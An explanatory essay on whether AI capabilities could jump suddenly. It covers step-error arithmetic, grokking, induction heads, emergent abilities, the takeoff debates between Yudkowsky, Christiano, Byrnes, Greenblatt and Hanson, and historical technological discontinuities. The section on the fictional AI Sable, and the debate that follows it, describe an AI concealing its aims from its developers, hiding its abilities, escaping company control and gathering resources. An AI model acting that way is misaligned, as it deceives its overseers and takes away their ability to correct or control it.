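Many tasks, such as writing a program or running an experiment, consist of a long chain of steps. If an AI system succeeds at each step with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. If p rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, the chance of completing a 100-step task rises from about 37 to about 90 per cent. The longest task the system completes at least half the time grows from about 69 steps to about 693.

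| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Under 0.01% | Practically 0% | About 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% | About 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | About 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | About 6,931 steps |

The system in each row makes a tenth as many errors as the one in the row above and can complete tasks about ten times as long. How large the improvement looks depends on the length of the task. Raising per-step reliability from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 9 percentage points to the success rate on a 10-step task and 53 on a 100-step task. On a 1,000-step task, the success rate rises from almost zero to more than a third.

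The same improvement would barely show up in a test of single steps. On 200 questions, the system would go from about two mistakes to one or none, which could easily be luck. Most of the practical effect appears only in long tasks, which are slow and expensive to test.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Real errors tend to cluster, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a system never fails on half its tasks and makes mistakes on 2 per cent of steps in the other half. Its average success per step is still 99 per cent, but it completes about 57 per cent of 100-step tasks, not 37. Cutting its errors tenfold then raises success to about 91 per cent, a gain of 34 points where the simple formula gives 53. In the extreme case, a system either completes a whole task or fails it from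 the start. The same tenfold cut then raises task success only from 99 to 99.9 per cent.

A single hard step can also cancel the effect. If every task includes one decision that the system gets right half the time, it will succeed at no more than 50 per cent of tasks, even if it is nearly perfect at every other step.

The other assumption, that one mistake ruins everything, often makes the formula too pessimistic. A programmer who runs the code and sees it fail can usually fix it. If a system caught and repaired nine out of ten of its own mistakes, its effective success rate per step would rise from 99 to 99.9 per cent. So a small addition that lets a system check its work could help as much as cutting its mistakes tenfold, provided the system doesn't also "correct" steps that were right.

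### A missing part that held other abilities back

When a task requires several abilities, the weakest one limits the result. A system might write good code and plan well but lose track of what it did an hour ago and keep starting over. Better planning would help it little, but reliable memory could immediately make all its other skills useful. GPT-5.6 Sol improved in this way on the puzzle games once it could keep its earlier reasoning.

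Researchers have isolated the effect most clearly in very small transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, parts that copy information from earlier positions in the text. One kind, the induction head, continues patterns that have already appeared. If "Ada Lovelace" occurs early in a document and "Ada" comes up again, the head predicts "Lovelace". The trick normally takes two layers:

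1. A head in the first layer marks each word with the word before it, so "Lovelace" carries the mark "preceded by Ada".
2. When "Ada" appears again, a head in the next layer looks for a word with that mark, finds "Lovelace" and copies it.

A one-layer transformer can't do this, because the marks don't exist yet when its heads search for them. Two-layer transformers learn to do it from ordinary training. Olsson and colleagues (2022) tested whether the missing mark was the obstacle by altering the attention calculation so that each position automatically carried some information about the word before it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, reports that one-layer models with this alteration learned to use the earlier part of a text to improve their later predictions. Researchers call this ability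 in-context learning, and one-layer models otherwise never develop it.

The experiment is good evidence of cause and effect because the researchers changed one component and the ability appeared. But the altered models were tiny, and an ordinary two-layer transformer learns the same skill anyway. The result supports the idea that one missing part can block an ability completely, but it doesn't show whether today's large models lack such a part.

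In large models, the missing part has often been a way to keep training from breaking down. As networks and computer clusters grow, the adjustments to the weights can become too large or too small to be useful, or the chips can run out of memory. The Dwarkesh Podcast experimenters think research on model design was valuable mainly because it removed such obstacles, which let developers use more compute. A small-scale trial of such a fix shows little benefit, because training wasn't breaking down at that scale.

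Josephson describes a similar case in multi-query attention, a 2019 change that reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers first tried it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little. It became important once models grew large enough to be limited by memory. A component's value thus depends on what currently limits the system, so an edit that has no effect now may have a large one two years later.

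Adding a missing part to a system can unlock only the ability that the rest of the system already has. Something else then becomes the weakest part, so the large gain comes only once unless that part is just as easy to fix. Developers can't measure the hidden ability directly while the first part is missing, so they may have little idea beforehand how large the gain will be.

### Abrupt gains during training

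A network can also gain an ability abruptly during training, with no change to its design. In this kind of phase change, its overall loss still falls smoothly. Barez and colleagues warn that a small increase in training time or model size could therefore produce a qualitative change in behaviour. A developer who extended a run slightly for an unrelated reason might give the model a new ability.

The best-understood example is grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022. They trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock face, so that 9 + 5 makes 2. The networks soon gave correct answers to the sums they had trained on but did little better than chance on new ones. After a long period of further training with no visible progress, their accuracy on new sums rose sharply.

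Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined the inner workings of such a network and found that it had learned to add using trigonometric identities. This general method had formed gradually while the network seemed to be making no progress and still relied mostly on memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped when the general method was complete and training removed the memorised answers.

Varma and colleagues (2023) explained grokking as a contest between memorising and the general method, in which a penalty on large weights favours whichever is more efficient. They used this explanation to correctly predict new variants of grokking, including networks that lose the general method again. Liu and colleagues (2023) could produce or remove grokking by changing the overall size of the starting weights. This requires changing only one number, so in these networks a small change can decide whether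 a sudden gain happens.

It is unclear how far this applies to large language models. They train on enormous, varied collections of text and usually see each passage only a few times, while the networks in grokking experiments train repeatedly on a small set of examples. Barez and colleagues mention conceptually similar behaviour in general-purpose models, but say nobody has shown that the numerical findings carry over.

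Induction heads are a closer match, because they appear in models trained on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, which reflects how well it uses what it has already read. This gap grew abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, just as the induction heads formed, while the overall loss showed only a small bump. When the researchers built information about the preceding token into each attention key, the jump came earlier in models with several layers. Singh and colleagues (2024) later found, in controlled settings, that many heads become induction heads gradually and that their combined effect produces the sharp change.

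Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation for why such jumps rarely show in the overall loss. In their quantisation model, a network learns many separate skills, each of them abruptly, and tends to learn the most frequently useful ones first. Because some skills are useful far more often than others, the network learns them at different times, and the many small drops in loss add up to a smooth curve. Suppose a network learns to write working malicious code, and this lowers the loss by 3 units on one prediction in 10,000. The average loss would fall by only 0.0003, and an engineer watching it would not notice.

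The quantisation model is a theory that a smooth curve alone can't confirm, because gradual learning would also produce one. The model suggests a limit on how much one phase change can do. If each skill is separate, acquiring one doesn't change the others. A broad leap would need a skill that many others depend on, and in-context learning is the nearest known example.

### Are the jumps an effect of scoring?

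In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small language models lacked and larger ones suddenly had. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) objected that the suddenness often came from the scoring, because many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose a model must produce five digits, and its chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent. Its chance of getting all five right rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. As with long tasks, the chances multiply, which makes steady improvement look like a late surge.

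To test the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues used arithmetic problems on which OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models had seemed to improve suddenly. When they scored the same kind of answers by their closeness to the correct one, the sharp rise became smooth. By choosing a harsh enough score, they also created apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any.

Their objection explains some reported jumps but not all. Barez and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 to 2026 that found sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in a network's internal workings during a single training run. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), for example, grouped training examples whose loss fell in similar ways and found concepts the network had learned abruptly, with no matching sudden change in the overall loss. Researchers still can't always tell which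 jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

Even when a skill improves smoothly, success at a real task that depends on it can rise sharply. A bank transfer reaches the right person only if every digit of the account number is correct, and a program with one wrong character may not run. For tasks like these, an all-or-nothing score measures what people care about. A model whose score rises from 3 to 59 per cent has become much more useful, or much more dangerous, even if its accuracy on single digits improved gradually.

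Schaeffer and colleagues' result does change the chance of being surprised, because someone who had tracked the model's accuracy digit by digit could have seen the threshold coming. That would not have worked for grokking, because the loss on new sums also stays high for a long time and then drops sharply. Nanda and colleagues could see the general method forming only by measuring the inside of the network, and they devised that measure after working out how the finished network solved the problem.

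## Could one missing idea separate weak AI from superintelligence?

The most extreme version of the hypothesis is that today's AI lacks one key idea, and that whoever finds it could turn an unimpressive system into a superintelligence with little further work. Astral Codex Ten describes this as an insight that turns "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into "true intelligence", with no gradual progress in between. Nobody has found such an idea or shown that one exists. Supporters of the hypothesis mainly cite the human brain as evidence, while critics mainly cite the way people usually invent things.

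A new idea can be important without having a sudden effect. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists new approaches to AI as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The others are larger versions of existing systems, big groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves itself. People disagree most about how much work would remain once a new approach began to show results.

### What evolution did between apes and humans

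Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived roughly six or seven million years ago. A human brain is now about three times the size of a chimpanzee's but has the same main parts. Chimpanzees use simple tools, such as sticks to fish for termites, while humans have built spacecraft that took them to the Moon.

Yudkowsky takes the gap between chimpanzees and humans as evidence that a modest change in design can have an enormous effect. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, he said that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of humans' "brain tech" but less than 10 per cent of humans' impact on the environment. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so it can't have supplied separate genes for physics, chemistry and metallurgy. It selected brains for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people, and those brains could later build a nuclear plant.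 So a design close to the chimpanzee's worked across far more fields. Yudkowsky thinks a small change to an AI's design may have a similar effect.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) asks what the fossil record implies about the returns on bigger brains. According to *New report*, Yudkowsky's post announcing the paper, most of the difference between modern humans and Australopithecus, an early relative with a brain near the size of a chimpanzee's, was probably better "software". Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a bigger brain had been enough, humans would probably have appeared much sooner. That favours a better algorithm over more hardware. But evolution had millions of years to improve the software, and the fossils don't show whether most of the improvement came from one change or from hundreds.

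Christiano accepts that the leap happened but denies that we should expect AI to repeat it. In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he says evolution was not primarily selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so it is unsurprising that simple changes could make them much better at those things. AI developers do push for usefulness, and they would find such changes along the way. An AI at the chimpanzee stage would then look nothing like a chimpanzee, because its developers would already have made it as useful as they could.

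Culture also explains much of the human advantage. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and the first nuclear reactor started up in 1942. Brains changed little over that time. Biology gave people the ability to learn from one another, and knowledge then accumulated over thousands of generations. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* treats this as a reason not to compare evolution with AI training at all. An animal's brain takes billions of learning steps during its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when the animal dies, before evolution takes its next step. Once humans could pass on what they knew, rapid progress was bound to follow. Developers don't discard what their models learn the way evolution does, and language models start from the written record of human culture, so they have already had much of the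 benefit of cultural learning.

That still leaves the question of why only humans built up so much culture. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives very rough odds for three explanations:

- 40 per cent that culture pays off only once a species has certain other skills
- 45 per cent that evolution overlooked it, because teaching requires several individuals and selection acts mostly on each one separately
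- 15 per cent that cultural skills are themselves complex and depend on earlier abilities.

Only the explanation that evolution overlooked culture supports Christiano. The others suggest that even a designer aiming for culture would have seen a sudden gain. For example, a small gain in copying accuracy can double how long a skill survives. If each learner copies the skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the first failure comes on average at the tenth attempt. At 95 per cent, it comes at the twentieth. Long tasks are so sensitive to an AI system's error rate for the same reason.

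AI researchers can overlook things too. Much of the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, but they now underlie every leading AI system. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* suggests that probably no one would have predicted the huge benefits of culture for chimpanzees before seeing an example.

Yudkowsky and Christiano read the same history differently. Yudkowsky focuses on the difference between the two designs, which seems small, while Christiano stresses that evolution was selecting for something other than progress towards a technological civilisation. Breeding monkeys for such progress could in principle test the two views, though nobody can run that experiment. Christiano would expect fairly steady improvement, but Yudkowsky's view suggests that the monkeys would achieve little for a long time and then a great deal. Yudkowsky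 concedes that the path should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for general ability.

### Byrnes's argument from the cortex

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would work like a brain, has written the most detailed recent case for a sudden leap. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that a small group could build superintelligence with few resources and almost no warning. "Foom" is slang for an explosive rise in ability. He estimates that over 95 per cent of people who work on AI safety and governance expect large language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence, so he is in a small minority. His argument runs as follows:

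1. Large language models will never become superintelligent, whatever developers add to them.
2. The human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out. A machine using something similar could become superintelligent.
3. Training that machine would take very little compute.
4. Once the machine did anything impressive, another 0 to 30 person-years of research would make it superintelligent.
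5. The whole step would therefore take two years at most, and possibly no time at all.

Byrnes treats the cortex as proof that such an algorithm exists. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he considers it more or less uniform, with connections that start out random. The plan for the whole brain also has to fit into the genome. Yet people used brains with this one design to invent farming, science and rockets, and a person given an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better at using it within hours. Byrnes expects future AI to be able to learn unfamiliar work too, so engineers would not have to adapt it for each industry because each copy could learn the work itself.

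The brain proves that a small physical system can be a general learner, but it doesn't show that such a learner is simple enough for people to discover all at once. Byrnes himself says that there are dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, despite decades of work and billions of dollars.

Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics chip could train a human-level system from scratch. He expects the training to need at least 1,000 times less compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips could do this in just over three weeks at full speed, which is close to his guess of a couple of weeks for a training run. He bases his compute estimate on his views about which computations the brain performs, and he defends it elsewhere. One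 person who replied to him estimated that a human lifetime of brain computation takes roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, 15 times the 2 × 10^22 figure, and would cost about $200,000 in 2025. Even at that figure, a small company could afford the run.

Byrnes's estimate of the remaining research is more unusual. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario, assumes millions of person-years of work between AI that seems irrelevant to superintelligence and superintelligence itself. His upper limit is 30 person-years, equivalent to 15 people working for two years. His estimate is so low because he thinks most of the work comes earlier. Language models quickly reach human-level knowledge by imitating human text, but a brain-like system would have to learn everything from scratch. To do valuable intellectual work that language models can't do, it would already need language, reasoning and the ability to learn new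 subjects. By then its makers would have solved nearly every problem standing between them and superintelligence.

They could also easily make it better than a person by adding neurons, running it faster, or copying it and letting the copies share what they had learned. Recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for the difficulty of raising a system's intelligence by a further step, would be low over this whole range. Takeoff would be fast even if the AI never improved itself, although self-improvement might shorten it further.

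Byrnes estimates that AI will go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent in zero to two years, and he doesn't rule out that this could happen within one training run, perhaps within a week. Only the low end of that range is close to a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense, although outsiders might also miss a two-year takeoff. Byrnes compares the likely starting point to probabilistic programming, a niche area of software with some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses. He expects superintelligence to arrive while the developers are still testing, before they have released a product or even used the system much themselves. Tests might also mislead them, because an AI that keeps learning could fail at a task and work out how to do it days later.

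The "small change" in this argument is the addition of the last few parts to a nearly complete design for a new approach, not a minor edit to a language model. This last step takes little research effort and compute. Byrnes expects finding the new approach to be hard, and says it will probably take 5 to 25 years.

### What AlphaZero does and doesn't show

Byrnes's favourite comparison is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned board games only by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond any human took very little more. He expects a brain-like AI to pass through the human range in the same way.

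Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, checked this against the published results for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. In his reply to Byrnes, he reads the training chart as showing a rise from about the level of the thousandth-best human Go player at hour 15 to somewhat above the best at hour 40. An overseer who looked only every two days could have missed the whole rise, but DeepMind's engineers saw it because they were tracking the program's playing strength.

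Greenblatt thinks one run's chart exaggerates the speed of progress, partly because a network can be the wrong size for the amount of training it has had. He estimates that if developers chose the best network at each level of compute, going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. He puts that gain at about 5.5 standard deviations, a measure of how far a player is from the average. For AI that matches top humans, he expects each tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the same gain would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute, which a developer would need years to assemble.

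The speed also depends on where one starts counting. Go and chess programs took many years to pass through the human range if one includes the earlier programs, which combined search with human knowledge. Byrnes accepts this and compares today's language models to those earlier programs, and the brain-like AI to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt objects that this is a different scenario from a small team surprising an unprepared world. If the comparison holds, language models will already be doing a large share of human work when a new method overtakes them, and the new method will use enormous amounts of compute and take a year or two.

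Board games are also unusually easy to learn by self-play. The rules are fixed, the program can play millions of games at no risk, and each one ends with a definite result. Running a company or developing a drug gives much slower and less certain feedback. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that there is no barrier at the human level in one game, but weak evidence about how quickly a general system would pass that level.

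### Hanson: thousands of small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson has argued against a single decisive insight since late 2008, when he debated Yudkowsky online. The two debated the subject again in person in 2011. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, which a brain manages with a large collection of well-honed modules. He argues that an AI that could outdo people at mental tasks generally would need thousands of good modules, far more than one project could produce. He compares a lone project inventing superintelligence to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who hopes to forge "industry" in his workshop and rule the town with it. Industry required thousands of inventions made in thousands of places.

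Hanson explains the human advantage over other primates in the same way. The modules in human brains differ only a little from those of other primates, but enough to let people pass on innovations, which accumulated. He asks how a small project could improve software faster than the rest of the world combined, when others are also trying and sell their improvements to anyone who wants them.

Later developments partly contradict Hanson. In nine years of AI research, ending in the early 1990s, he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. The transformer has since done so. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over the older LSTM grows with scale. A single transformer design now handles language, programming and images without engineers having to write a module for each.

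Hanson's other claim, that cheaper hardware drives most progress in software, has held up better. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that training compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance at the frontier. So no leading laboratory seems to have had a secret that put it far ahead of the others, though a company's private techniques mattered more among smaller models. But the study covered only language models, so it doesn't show what a different kind of learning algorithm would do, and its findings are consistent with Byrnes's view.

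### Christiano: worse versions first

Christiano's argument that slightly worse versions come first holds however many parts intelligence has. Even if one idea matters more than all the rest, a poor version of it would still be valuable. He adds that new technologies generally start out worse than the ones they replace, as solar panels, digital computers, early cars and deep learning did. In an important field, people notice the new technology and invest heavily in it well before it overtakes the old one, so by then there are years of data. He considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

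Yudkowsky argues that an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights needn't have 95 per cent of the final system's intelligence, and may have almost none of its effect. He suggests that no earlier paper with all but one of the ideas behind Bitcoin produced a currency with a tenth as many transactions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, added very little to existing AI technology by his account, yet its results were far above the earlier trend.

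Another critic says that Christiano's rule depends on how a field is defined. AI as a whole is crowded, which should make its progress smooth, but the technique that turns out to matter may have had only a handful of people working on it. The Wright brothers had few competitors in their own field, even though many people were working on balloons and airships. Christiano replies that such surprises account for only a small share of technological progress. Byrnes also concedes that sudden, potentially very profitable breakthroughs are rare, though he can list a few, such as wheels on suitcases.

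Christiano and Byrnes are closer than they seem on how much work could precede an apparent jump. Christiano allows that a private project might put in something like 20 person-years before announcing anything, so that its own staff see steady progress and outsiders see a jump. That figure is well within Byrnes's range of 0 to 30 person-years. They disagree about whether such a small effort could now produce something that matters to the whole world. Christiano thinks surprises of this kind are getting smaller relative to the field as more money goes into AI. Even so, he gave a 10 to 20 per cent probability to the kind of abrupt world Yudkowsky describes.

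### What would hold a new approach back?

Byrnes asks defenders of gradual progress to name an obstacle that would let the new AI do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He argues that if speed, size and copying are all easy to add, gradual progress requires something else to be hard, and he can't see what that would be.

Greenblatt points to efficiency. He expects the first versions of a brain-like AI to need perhaps 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain to match top experts, and closing that gap to take a long time. He expects the method to work first on very large clusters, so someone will automate big parts of AI research on such a cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He also expects developers to combine the new method with language models, so its gains would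 blend into the existing trend.

Byrnes doubts that the combination would help. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means, and a module in her brain that made her repeat his words would get in the way of her learning. Greenblatt replies that language models do more than repeat, because they gain general skills from imitation. Training on miscellaneous code, for example, makes them better at other tasks. Humans also learn from what others do, and he thinks developers could get more out of human data than a brain does.

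Another reply to Byrnes argues from evolution. Natural selection proceeds in small steps and keeps only changes that help, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many innovations that were each useful alone. If there were 20, a team that had found 12 might have an AI that is very expensive to run, or one about as capable as an unskilled worker, and would still need a lot of work to find the other eight.

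But engineers who copy a finished brain needn't follow evolution's order. Modern steam engines developed from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. Byrnes says much the same of the brain. Each part may have been useful to some animal, but a machine with half of them would be worse than existing language models at everything it could do, so nobody would notice it. He adds that neuroscientists have published about 100,000 papers on the brain's details, which researchers could quickly use once they understood the general plan.

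The steam-engine reply shows that an abrupt last step is possible, but not that it is likely. Such a step would require researchers to copy the brain closely and find the crucial part last. Every partial version would also have to be useless, but animals with simpler brains than ours function well enough.

### Does the history of language models help?

In July 2026, Byrnes added a note to his essay addressing the common belief that language models have improved through a long series of algorithmic gains that add up to a huge total over many years. If so, a brain-like AI might need a similarly long series, which would count against his argument. The note refers to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), in which he argues that this account is somewhat misleading. Leaving aside the transformer and the 2022 correction to the balance between network size and amount of training text,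 he estimates that better learning algorithms have cut training compute by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year.

He checks his figures against nanochat, a small open-source model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests this breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
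|---|---|
| Better training text | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Tuning the software to the chips and the task | 2.5 |
| Total | 600 |

These are guesses that multiply to the right answer, and other combinations would too. Byrnes concludes that researchers soon get close to the best a given method can do, and that they would with a brain-like method as well. They should get there even faster with a brain-like method, because it wouldn't rely on huge collections of text and its low compute needs would let them run many experiments. He calls the comparison weak evidence and admits he has never trained a language model.

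The same estimate can support Greenblatt's view. If seven years of better learning algorithms bring only a fivefold efficiency gain, a brain-like AI that starts out 1,000 times less efficient than a brain could stay expensive for a long time. Byrnes's conclusion holds only if the first working version is already close to the efficiency limit. Evidence from language models can't settle whether it will be, because nobody knows how efficient the first version of an undiscovered algorithm will be.

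### Do language models lack the algorithm at all?

Byrnes's whole argument depends on his belief that language models can't become superintelligent. He states this belief in *Foom & Doom 1* but doesn't defend it there. His test for general AI is whether it could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. He says he could be wrong and that the answer should be clear quite soon.

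Several respondents think language models may already have the main ingredient. One cites Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and AI and wrote that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The respondent who cites him also points out that several newer designs match the transformer without substantially beating it, which suggests that they all share one limit and most gains come from scale. Another respondent answered that the limit may come from the approach these designs have in common, and a very different algorithm might not have it.

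A commenter who has built models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, thinks that the cortex and the transformer do roughly the same job of predicting the world. On that view, language models lack what the deeper parts of the brain supply, and general AI will be a language model with some additions. The missing idea might then be a modest component that a company with huge data centres and many users adds to a model it already tests all the time. The jump would have more compute behind it than in Byrnes's scenario, but it would also be much more conspicuous because more people would be watching.

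Byrnes cites languages invented by children as evidence that brains do something language models don't. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language with its own grammar, whereas he argues that a language model trained on no grammatical text would never produce grammatical text. The contrast is less clear than he suggests, because Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel showed in 2017 that groups of simple AI agents with a shared task could invent signals with consistent meanings and combine them. The agents' language was very basic, but they had no human text to copy.

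GPT-6 Astra later succeeded at unfamiliar games, which required learning on the spot, the ability he considers the core of intelligence. That makes his belief somewhat harder to defend. But playing a game with fixed rules is still far from running a company, so his test remains unresolved.

In 2025, Greenblatt estimated about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, assuming that no better-resourced group has built powerful AI first and that others aren't deliberately holding back. He thought a less extreme jump more likely, giving about a 10 per cent chance to a sudden advance worth at least two years of overall progress, or perhaps 400 times the effective compute, before AI can fully automate AI research. He said that his 3 per cent estimate might change on reflection,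 and that people in AI safety tend to underrate such jumps.

### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrate a sudden, unnoticed change with a fictional story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They don't offer its details as a forecast.

A company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable. Unlike the models of 2025, Sable has a long-term memory and keeps performing better as more chips run it side by side. It also reasons mostly in strings of numbers instead of English, so people can't simply read its chain of thought. Before releasing it, Galvanic runs it on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to work on famous unsolved problems in mathematics. That is 3.2 million chip-hours, more than DeepSeek-V3's entire pretraining took. During the run, Sable works out that it could pursue its own aims better outside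 the company's control, and it conceals this from the staff. It becomes superintelligent only much later, after escaping and gathering money and computers.

Each of Sable's design differences is easy to imagine as an ordinary product improvement, and the long run needs no new training design. The run is dangerous because the company has never tested Sable under anything like those conditions. Although the run takes little programming, it occupies a whole data centre, and the engineers already know that Sable improves with more chips. They could have tried 2,000 chips and then 20,000, and looked for changes in Sable's behaviour before using them all.

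In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky sketched a similar chain of events, in which a laboratory uses an AI to redesign itself, gets excited by the results and gives it ten times the computing time. The AI then discovers that it should hide its abilities. He meant the story as a counterexample, to show that an AI can have a much greater effect than a close predecessor, and stressed that his view didn't depend on it.

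Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, objected to the book's picture of a sudden break. He argued that if developers were failing to give AI systems the right goals, the systems' behaviour should get visibly worse as they became more capable, so developers would notice and could act. This is Christiano's argument applied to behaviour, since a slightly less dangerous Sable would come first and misbehave in smaller ways.

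Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI's good conduct while it can't yet escape or seize power is poor evidence of how it will behave once it can. In 2021, Yudkowsky had also described how the warning might look from inside a company. An AI that partly understands its situation would start to avoid some of the actions its operators would object to, and the operators would most likely be pleased with its behavior.

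Barak's objection is strongest for AI systems too weak to hide what they do, or that don't yet realise anyone is watching. Their faults should be visible, so a rising number of faults would be a warning, but a falling number is harder to interpret. If developers correct every fault they see, the system will behave better whether they have changed its aims or only taught it which faults to hide, and they can't tell which from its behaviour alone.

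## Have earlier technologies jumped this suddenly, and did people notice?

Technologies have occasionally made more than a century's worth of ordinary progress in one step. Most of these jumps came from large projects whose builders could hardly miss the result, though outsiders have sometimes taken years to recognize it.

### How often does technology jump?

The research group AI Impacts (2015) began collecting historical jumps to help judge whether AI is likely to make one, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the main results. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions from acquaintances, online questions and a public bounty for strong examples. Where they could find data, they picked something measurable, such as the height of the tallest building or the speed of a message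 across the Atlantic, which gave them 38 trends.

They measured each jump by how long the earlier trend would have taken to get there:

size of jump in years = (gain since the last record ÷ earlier gain per year) − years since the last record

Suppose a record stood at 600 units and had been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later a new invention reached 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Only five years had passed, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers compared growth rates in the same way for trends that grow by a percentage each year.

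A jump counts as large if it is at least 100 years. Sparse or noisy data can produce apparent jumps by chance, so a jump counts as robust only if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend. Ten events met both conditions.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 100 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
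| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
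| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or about 32 per cent, contained at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, because it looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researchers extend. The *Great Eastern* seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But British warships, which the researchers used as a stand-in for ships in general, had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend.

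### What does that imply for AI?

These results are hard to turn into a probability. Grace gives a rate of about one large, robust jump per thousand years of each trend, so a single AI trend would have about a 2 per cent chance of such a jump over 20 years. She also reports that these jumps made up 1.4 per cent of new data points. If an AI trend sets one new record a year, the chance over the same 20 years would be about 25 per cent. The two estimates differ because many of the historical trends went decades or centuries between records, while AI sets them often.

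A century of progress is also a poor unit for measuring jumps in a field that moves as fast as AI. Explosives improved about fourfold in the thousand years before 1945, so a doubling equaled 500 years of progress. Ho and colleagues estimated that language-model training becomes 2.83 times as efficient each year, so a doubling equals eight months of progress. Even a thousandfold gain would equal less than seven years, short of the ten that AI Impacts requires for a "moderate" jump, although it would astonish the developer. AI could therefore make a dangerous jump that this study would not count.

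AI Impacts found large jumps in 11 of 16 trends in a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six trends closer to a product's overall performance. That fits Christiano's argument that worse versions come first, since people work hardest on what they care about most and leave fewer easy gains behind. By analogy, a score on one AI test should jump more readily than the general usefulness of AI systems. But six trends are very few, and the researchers chose them informally.

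Only two of the trends, chess and image recognition, concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years' progress. In image recognition, a neural network called AlexNet won a well-known 2012 competition by a wide margin. It was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, although that trend was based on just two years of results.

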